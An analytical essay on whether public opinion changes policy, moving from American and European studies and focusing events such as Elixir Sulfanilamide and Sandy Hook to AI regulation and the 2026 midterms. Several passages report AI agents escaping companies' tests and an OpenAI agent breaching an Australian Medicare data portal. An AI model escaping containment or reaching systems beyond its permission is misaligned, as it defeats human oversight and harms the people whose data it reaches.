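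After Enns corrected for this, the coefficient for the poor rose from 0.02 to 0.33, and the one for the affluent fell from 0.46 to 0.31. Enns shows that these similar coefficients are not evidence of equal influence, because in simulations where policy ignored the poor completely, the corrected method still indicated that policy responded to them. The groups' opinions are too similar for these data to show how much influence each group had. For the public as a whole, Enns found that opinion predicted policy about as strongly as interest groups' positions did.

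Gilens and Page's claim that average citizens have almost no influence is therefore unsupported, but nobody has shown that influence is equal. The data also provide little information about the very rich, since the "affluent" households had incomes of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. Page argued in a debate published by the Center for Political Studies that multimillionaires and billionaires want quite different policies from everyone else.

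### Evidence from Europe

Rasmussen, Reher and Toshkov (2019) compared opinion and policy on 20 issues in 31 European countries. Countries where more people supported a policy were more likely to have it, and differences in political institutions explained little of the variation.

Several European studies also find that governments favour the better-off. Elsässer, Hense and Schäfer (2021) found that German policy followed the preferences of people with high incomes and high-status jobs much more closely than those of the poor. Private money matters less in German campaigns than in American ones, so donations are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Schakel reported a similar inequality in the Netherlands and Mathisen in Norway, but Enns lists both among the studies that use the flawed method. Persson and Sundell titled their comparison of many countries *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, which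 is probably the safest description of the European evidence for now.

### Why popular proposals fail

In Gilens and Page's data, the government adopted only about 30% of the changes that a narrow majority wanted. Even when 80% of the public favoured a change, the government adopted it only about 43% of the time. The count stops after four years, so some of the remaining changes may have become law later, but Gilens and Page report that most adoptions came within two years.

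This bias towards the status quo affects the affluent too. Bashir found that when at least 80% of them favoured a change, they got it 52% of the time, compared with 47% for middle-income people. Proposals with strong support from both the affluent and interest groups still failed 44% of the time.

Much of the bias comes from the number of people who can stop a bill. In the United States, a bill normally has to get through a committee, the House, the Senate (where most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate) and the president. Because opponents need to win at only one of these four stages, a bill with an independent 80% chance of getting through each would become law only 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

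Interest groups make policy even harder to change because they more often defend existing policy than try to change it. When any groups took a position on a proposed change, most opposed it in 55% of cases and most supported it in 36%. Gilens and Page estimate that a proposal has a 16% chance of adoption when five powerful groups strongly oppose it and none favour it.

Salience, the weight people give an issue relative to others, helps to overcome such opposition. Page and Shapiro found that policy matched opinion most closely on salient issues where opinion had made a large and lasting shift, and Lax and Phillips also found that salience helped. An issue can have broad support without being salient. Most people may tell a pollster that they favour a rule but never consider it when they vote, while the few companies that would have to obey it focus on it closely.

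Elections also make officials more responsive to public opinion, though less so just after a win. Canes-Wrone and Shotts (2004) found that American presidents' budget proposals followed public opinion more closely when an election was near. Huber and Gordon (2004) studied about 22,000 criminal sentences in Pennsylvania and found that judges became harsher as their own elections approached.

### How disasters put an issue on the agenda

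A disaster can make an issue salient overnight. *After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) defines a focusing event as a sudden, rare and harmful event that policymakers and the public learn of at almost the same time. Such an event brings new attention to a problem and gives people already campaigning for change a powerful example.

Birkland compared hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that the political effect depended heavily on who was ready to use the event. Environmental groups had spent years pressing for stricter rules on oil spills. Congress had debated the subject since the 1970s without agreeing, then passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, 17 months after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska. Hurricanes do far more damage, but no comparable movement campaigned for laws to prevent it, so Congress mostly paid for repairs.

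Many focusing events produce no law. Attention may fade before anyone drafts a bill, people may disagree about the cause, or opponents may delay until news coverage ends. A government can also hold an inquiry or issue new guidance, which may be enough to satisfy the public.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937

In 1933 the Roosevelt administration asked Congress to replace the weak food and drug law of 1906. Makers of patent medicines fought the bill, and Congress argued for years over details such as which agency should police advertising. No version had passed by the autumn of 1937.

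That September the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug against infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze. The company checked the flavour, appearance and smell but not the safety, and no law required safety tests. In October, doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported that patients were dying. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to track down the bottles, and they recovered most of the 240 gallons the company had made. More than 100 people died, many of them children.

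The FDA could seize the medicine only because its label was false. The name "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. If Massengill had called it a solution, the agency would have had no case. The company paid a fine of about $26,000.

The deaths revived the stalled bill and led legislators to strengthen it. Earlier versions had not required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, but legislators added this requirement after the Secretary of Agriculture recommended it to Congress in November. A separate law in March 1938 settled the dispute over advertising. President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the first reports from Tulsa but five years after the first bill. The act required companies to send the FDA their safety evidence and let them start selling after 60 days unless the agency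 objected.

Congress could act within months because it already had a nearly finished bill and nobody could seriously dispute what had killed the patients. Similarly, in 1962, another drug bill had been losing support until news that thalidomide had caused birth defects led Congress to pass it. That law made companies prove that their drugs worked.

### Sandy Hook, 2012

On 14 December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. Polls soon after found that about 90% of Americans wanted background checks on all gun buyers. Senators Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, both of whom had high ratings from the National Rifle Association, proposed extending checks to sales at gun shows and online.

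The 2013 proposal to expand background checks on US gun buyers had clear majority support among the public, the issue was prominent, and the text was ready for a vote. On 17 April, the Senate voted 54 to 46 for it, six short of the 60 votes it needed. The National Rifle Association had campaigned against it, and many gun owners cared enough about the issue to base their vote on it, while most supporters of background checks had other priorities. The next federal elections were also 18 months away.

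Several states, including Connecticut and New York, did tighten their laws within months. But a mass shooting can also lead states to loosen their laws. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2020) found that a mass shooting increased by 15% the number of gun bills introduced in a state over the next year. In states with Republican legislatures, the number of new laws loosening gun restrictions rose sharply. In states with Democratic legislatures, they found no significant effect on the laws passed.

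Congress passed a modest gun law in June 2022, a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas. It added checks on buyers under 21 and paid for state programmes to prevent violence. It still did not require background checks for every sale, nine and a half years after Sandy Hook.

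## Public concern about AI and what lawmakers did

Regulating AI is popular in the United States, but until 2026 hardly anyone based their vote on it. Then concern rose, AI agents escaped from several companies' tests, and a national election followed within months. So far, lawmakers have responded mostly with statements, investigations and bills. Most of the new binding rules that voters clearly brought about concern data centres.

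### Support for regulation

Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 66% support for more AI regulation in October, up six points from December 2025, and 12% support for less. Majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%) and independents (56%) wanted more. Navigator is a progressive pollster, but neutral pollsters get similar answers. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults thought AI was developing "too fast", according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

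In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. 50% were more concerned, up from 37% in 2021, while 10% were more excited and 38% felt both equally. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that more people now worry that AI is moving too fast, and that young adults account for much of the growth in concern about education and the environment.

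Support for slowing AI down is harder to measure because pollsters ask about it in such different ways.

- In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults to choose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Rules won by 80% to 9%.
- In 2023 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, asked voters whether they would rather slow AI down or speed it up, and 72% chose slowing down.
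- In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that 64% of 2,000 adults thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe, or should never be developed.

The last figure combines two answers. Someone who would wait for proof of safety does not necessarily support a permanent ban like the one Sanders and Casar have proposed. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for a ban, so it had a reason to report the combined number.

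Gallup's question includes a tradeoff, slower development, but only in the abstract. Support would probably fall if a pollster mentioned a Chinese lead or a later cure for a disease, and would probably rise if the pollster mentioned the Hugging Face break-in. People who think AI is moving too fast have therefore not endorsed any particular way of slowing it, such as SB 27's cap on computing power for research.

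### How much people care

How important AI seems to the public also depends heavily on the question pollsters ask. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) collected two of the polls below just before the midterms. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) discusses the NBC News poll, and *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) gives the exit poll figure.

| Question | Answer | Pollster |
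| --- | --- | --- |
| Most important issue in deciding your vote, in your own words | AI or data centres: under 0.5% | New York Times/Siena, October 2026 |
| Most important problem facing the country | AI: 3% | Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 |
| Most important issue facing the country | AI data centres: 3% | NBC News, October 2026 |
| How much AI and data centres mattered to your vote | Crucial or major factor: 56% | NBC News exit poll, November 2026 |

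These numbers are consistent because a voter can have only one most important issue but any number of major factors, and a question that names data centres prompts people to care about them. The first three questions come closer to showing what might change a vote. Industry groups and safety groups could each honestly quote a poll that suited them.

Even 3% is a large rise for an issue that almost nobody voted on in 2024. In the New York Times/Siena poll of battleground states, AI ranked above crime and gun policy. Hashim and colleagues point out that gun safety has never been a top-five issue for most voters either, but that single-issue voters can decide a close race.

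### The vote of 99 to 1

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the ban to federal money for broadband. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

The margin greatly exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted to remove the ban. The decisive moment came the day before, when Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee abandoned a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened the ban to five years and spared some laws protecting children and performers. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats and needed a simple majority, so four defectors could defeat the ban, and Blackburn and Josh Hawley were already two of them. Once the ban's supporters saw that they would lose, they had little reason to go on record in favour of it. According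 to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, the ban collapsed less than 24 hours after the publication's editor had complained that AI safety groups kept losing every major policy fight.

The ban's defeat matched public opinion. In a YouGov poll published in June by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that opposed the ban, voters rejected it by about three to one. But other pressures could have produced the same result. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected to losing their own powers. Tennessee's music industry wanted to keep a state law against cloning singers' voices, and Blackburn said the compromise failed to protect children, creators and conservatives. Officials and organised groups probably did more to defeat the ban than general worry about AI did, though a popular ban would have been harder to defeat.

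### Later attempts, and what the states passed

House Republican leaders tried to put a similar ban into the annual defence bill in late 2025 and gave up in early December. President Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws on 11 December. In *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) describe the order as a victory for industry lobbyists over consumers and campaigners who had spent years pressing for state rules.

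Even this order made concessions to public opinion. It directed officials to draft a federal law overriding state AI laws, but to exempt state rules on child safety, data centres and state purchasing. The first two are among the AI issues that voters care about most. In Congress, the proposed ban on state AI laws also became narrower. In 2025 the House voted for a ten-year ban with no federal safety rules in return. The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and impose federal duties on developers. Public concern may have contributed to these changes, but so did the need for Democratic votes in the Senate.

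The National Conference of State Legislatures found that all 50 states considered AI bills in 2025, and that 38 of them adopted about 100 measures in total. Most of these measures deal with matters such as deepfakes, AI in health care and government agencies' own use of AI, and few address frontier risk. Only California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make frontier developers follow their own safety frameworks.

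The strongest evidence that public concern led to state law comes from children's use of chatbots. Parents whose teenagers had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots sued the companies and testified to legislators. California's SB 243, introduced in January 2025 and signed that October, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who mention suicide and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. As with Elixir Sulfanilamide, the victims were easy to identify and few politicians would argue against protecting them. Newsom nevertheless vetoed a stricter bill the day he signed SB 243, after the technology industry had campaigned against it.

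### Money and candidates in the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (WilmerHale, 2026), a law firm's advice to clients, describes AI as a "newly prominent issue" on which candidates of both parties campaigned, and expects it to top the new Congress's agenda. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), by the editor of Transformer, argues that AI did not seem to decide anyone's vote outside some local races and ballot measures. Both accounts can be true, because candidates can campaign on an issue without it changing the result. WilmerHale has a business reason to stress the issue, since it sells advice on congressional investigations.

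Two networks of super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums, tried to influence the result. Leading the Future, whose donors include investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and a federal law that overrides the states. Public First, which has received $40 million from Anthropic, wants binding safety rules. According to Gage, groups that favour safety or want to punish the industry spent $44.4 million, while groups opposed to strict rules spent $27.9 million. In *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Stan (2026) cites a different tracker that puts total spending slightly higher, at $79 million across 68 seats.

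Leading the Future spent the most on a competitive race in South Carolina, where it used $4.8 million to support the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." The next table groups Gage's list of main results by party.

| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz won | Darline Graham, Aaron Flint and Laurie Buckhout lost |
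| Public First | Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks and Scott Wiener won | Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer and Alex Mealer lost; Pete Ricketts won |

Party explains these results much better than AI policy does. Predicting that every Democrat in the table would win and every Republican would lose would have been right for 12 of the 13 candidates, while predicting that candidates backed by safety money would win and those backed by industry money would lose would have been right for only eight. In Florida, the two networks backed opposite sides of the same race, and the industry's candidate won, perhaps because he was a Democrat.

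Two smaller groups attacked ten candidates close to the AI industry, and all ten lost. Nine were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the groups' spending is hard to separate from the effect of that swing. The swing cannot explain the defeat of the tenth, the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, but one race is not much evidence that the spending worked.

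Candidates in a primary belong to the same party, so party does not affect the comparison between them. In June, the industry group Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. The safety group Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's spending did not produce a winner who opposed regulation.

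Campaign groups' own success rates are a poor measure of their influence because they can include races their candidates were already expected to win. Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency super PAC, advertised that about 92% of its candidates had won. White (2026) shows in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. By the morning after the election, crypto and AI groups together had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a known result, according to White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

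These losses could still change policy. White attributes much of the crypto groups' power in Congress to legislators' fear of them, and Hashim expects members to fear the AI industry's money less now. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the AI groups had begun to change tactics before election day because voters of both parties had turned against them. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

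Hashim therefore predicts that Congress will pass a frontier AI law stronger than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027. The main obstacle is President Trump, who has called AI safety risks a "hoax". WilmerHale counted 256 Democrats in the House and 55 in the Senate, with a few races undecided. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, so Democrats would need about 34 Republican votes in the House and 12 in the Senate. Hashim thinks Trump may sign such a law anyway, because he hates losing and AI companies are softening their opposition.

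Congress can investigate without the president's signature or 60 votes in the Senate. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the investigations that Democrats say they intend to begin in January, on subjects from AI companies to data centres. A subpoena can force a company to reveal how it tests its models, but not to improve those tests.

### Data centres on the ballot

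On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, most of them bans, temporary halts or tighter planning rules. Nearly half the measures were in Ohio. Opponents of data centres won 40, losing only in Harwood, North Dakota. Merchant (2026) notes in *A generative election* that Edgewater, Florida, put a ban into its city charter.

No committee, second chamber or president can block a ballot measure, so it avoids most of the obstacles that stop popular bills. These results are therefore the clearest case in 2026 of concern about AI turning directly into binding rules. The places that voted were not a random sample, because residents usually propose such measures where opposition is already strong. According to Reason, voters worried most about electricity prices, so their reasons had little to do with what frontier models can do.

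Democrats who opposed data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all of which had long been Republican (PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026)). In Texas, Gina Hinojosa had promised an immediate moratorium on new ones. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of planned growth in American data centre capacity. If that happened, local anger about electricity bills might slow AI more than any safety law has. But Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises the journalist Casey Newton's warning that AI companies can build elsewhere. They would still train the same models under the same rules, if any.

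### Lobbying and opinion in Europe

While American states were adding rules, the EU postponed some of its own. On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, published an open letter asking the Commission to pause the AI Act for two years, for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The next day a Commission spokesman said there would be no pause. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose report on competitiveness had shaped the Commission's agenda, also called for a delay to the high-risk rules. The Commission proposed such a delay on 19 November.

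Technology companies and their associations had also increased their spending on lobbying in Brussels, to €151 million a year from €113 million in 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence, calculated these totals from the industry's entries in the EU's register. At the same time, the US government was pressing the EU to relax its digital rules.

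This evidence does not prove that lobbying caused the delay. The companies asked for a two-year delay on everything, and got twelve to sixteen months for high-risk systems and none for frontier models. That outcome fits the official explanation, that the technical standards were late, at least as well as it fits industry pressure. Most likely, the missing standards gave the Commission a reason to reopen the law, and lobbying influenced what else it changed.

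European opinion gave legislators no obvious reason to delay. In a Eurobarometer survey of more than 26,000 people in spring 2024, 84% agreed that AI at work needs careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency, although more than 60% also had a positive view of robots and AI at work. In spring 2025, Pew found that a median of 53% of adults across 25 countries trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. But these surveys measured attitudes, and probably few voters knew when the rules on hiring software were due to start. Because this technical deadline drew so little public attention, legislators heard about it mainly from companies, along with a few campaign groups.

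### After the summer's incidents

The agent incidents of 2026 seem to be what Birkland calls focusing events, because they were sudden and alarming, and safety groups had proposals ready. The table lists the main responses.

| 2026 | Who acted | What they did | Kind of action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summer | Representative Ted Lieu | Proposed an emergency "kill switch" for AI models | Bill |
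| August to November | European Commission | Sent AI companies formal requests for information | Use of existing law |
| September | President Trump | Told the UN that the US would reject any global scheme to control AI | Statement |
| September | Sanders and Casar | Proposed banning superintelligence | Bill |
| September | Governor Newsom | Ordered a review of California's AI safety laws | Order to officials |
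| November | California's attorney general | Sued OpenAI | Use of existing law |
| November | Australian government | Planned stricter rules for AI | Statement of intent |
| December | California legislators | Introduced SB 27 and AB 1 | Bills |

Nothing in the table is a new binding rule for developers. Lieu could not find enough support for the kill switch, according to Michael Parekh's *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (2026), which summarises New York Times reporting. The chairman of the responsible House committee said a vote on AI legislation would probably not come until 2027. In Brussels, senior officials met on 4 September to discuss AI and spent the following weeks asking whether tougher rules would only hurt Europe if nobody else adopted them. The quickest responses came from officials who already had the legal powers to act without a legislature.

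Australia had a more direct reason to act than most governments because in June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, November).

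The breach came to light more slowly and did less harm than the Elixir Sulfanilamide poisonings, which made it less effective politically. News of the poisonings came within weeks, but the Australian government did not know about the breach for about three months. Legislators also found it hard to argue with more than 100 deaths, whereas a company can present a minor breach as a lesson learned.

Australian law could address late notice. The country's privacy law already requires organisations to report serious data breaches, but that duty is designed for whoever holds the data, and they may not know that anyone broke in. Requiring developers to report every escape to the affected government would cover those cases, without anyone first having to agree on how dangerous a model is.

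In September 2024 the Australian government had also proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, including testing, monitoring and human oversight. In December 2025 it dropped its plan for a separate AI law and chose to rely on existing law. Public support for regulation was high throughout. In a 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 77% of Australians thought AI regulation was necessary and only 30% thought existing laws were adequate. General concern had not been enough to save the proposal, but the Medicare breach gave the government a reason to reconsider.

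By November, five months after the breach and about two months after the government learned of it, Australia was at the planning stage. It is too early to call the Australian response a failure, since the US Congress took eight months to act on Elixir Sulfanilamide even though it already had a nearly finished bill. The case would support the focusing-event theory more strongly if the government introduced a bill it had been unwilling to introduce before June.

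### Which issues moved votes

Economic trouble is the simplest explanation for the Democrats' victory. CBS News (2026) concluded from its exit polls that the issues that had helped Trump in 2024 hurt his party two years later. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the result at least partly to anxiety about AI. Some of the economic concern could itself be about AI, since people who blame data centres for their electricity bills may tell a pollster that their main concern is the cost of living.

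The evidence of an effect on votes is strongest for data centres, but it is mixed outside the local measures. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed a data centre in their community voted for Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed one and still voted Republican. Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason suggests that Republicans had turned against data centres as well, which left Democrats little to gain from the issue. Struggling candidates may also have been quicker to try a new message. One poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters, but it came from Climate Power, a campaign group, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026).

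Jobs were prominent in the campaign, and protecting workers is one of the most popular goals in the AP-NORC poll. But voters worried about losing work to AI are hard to distinguish from those worried about work in general, so nobody can say how many votes the issue changed. States have passed binding laws in response to children's use of chatbots, and both parties campaigned on the issue, but there is little evidence that it decided any races.

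Frontier risk had the weakest effect on voters. One campaign advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a seat in Congress, though any Democrat would probably have won his San Francisco district. Yet California and New York passed their frontier laws in 2025, before AI mattered much in elections. A few committed legislators and safety groups pushed those laws through, in versions mild enough for most of the industry to accept. So far, public concern has helped lawmakers propose frontier rules and has made opposing them harder, but there is no good evidence that it has made any such rule binding.
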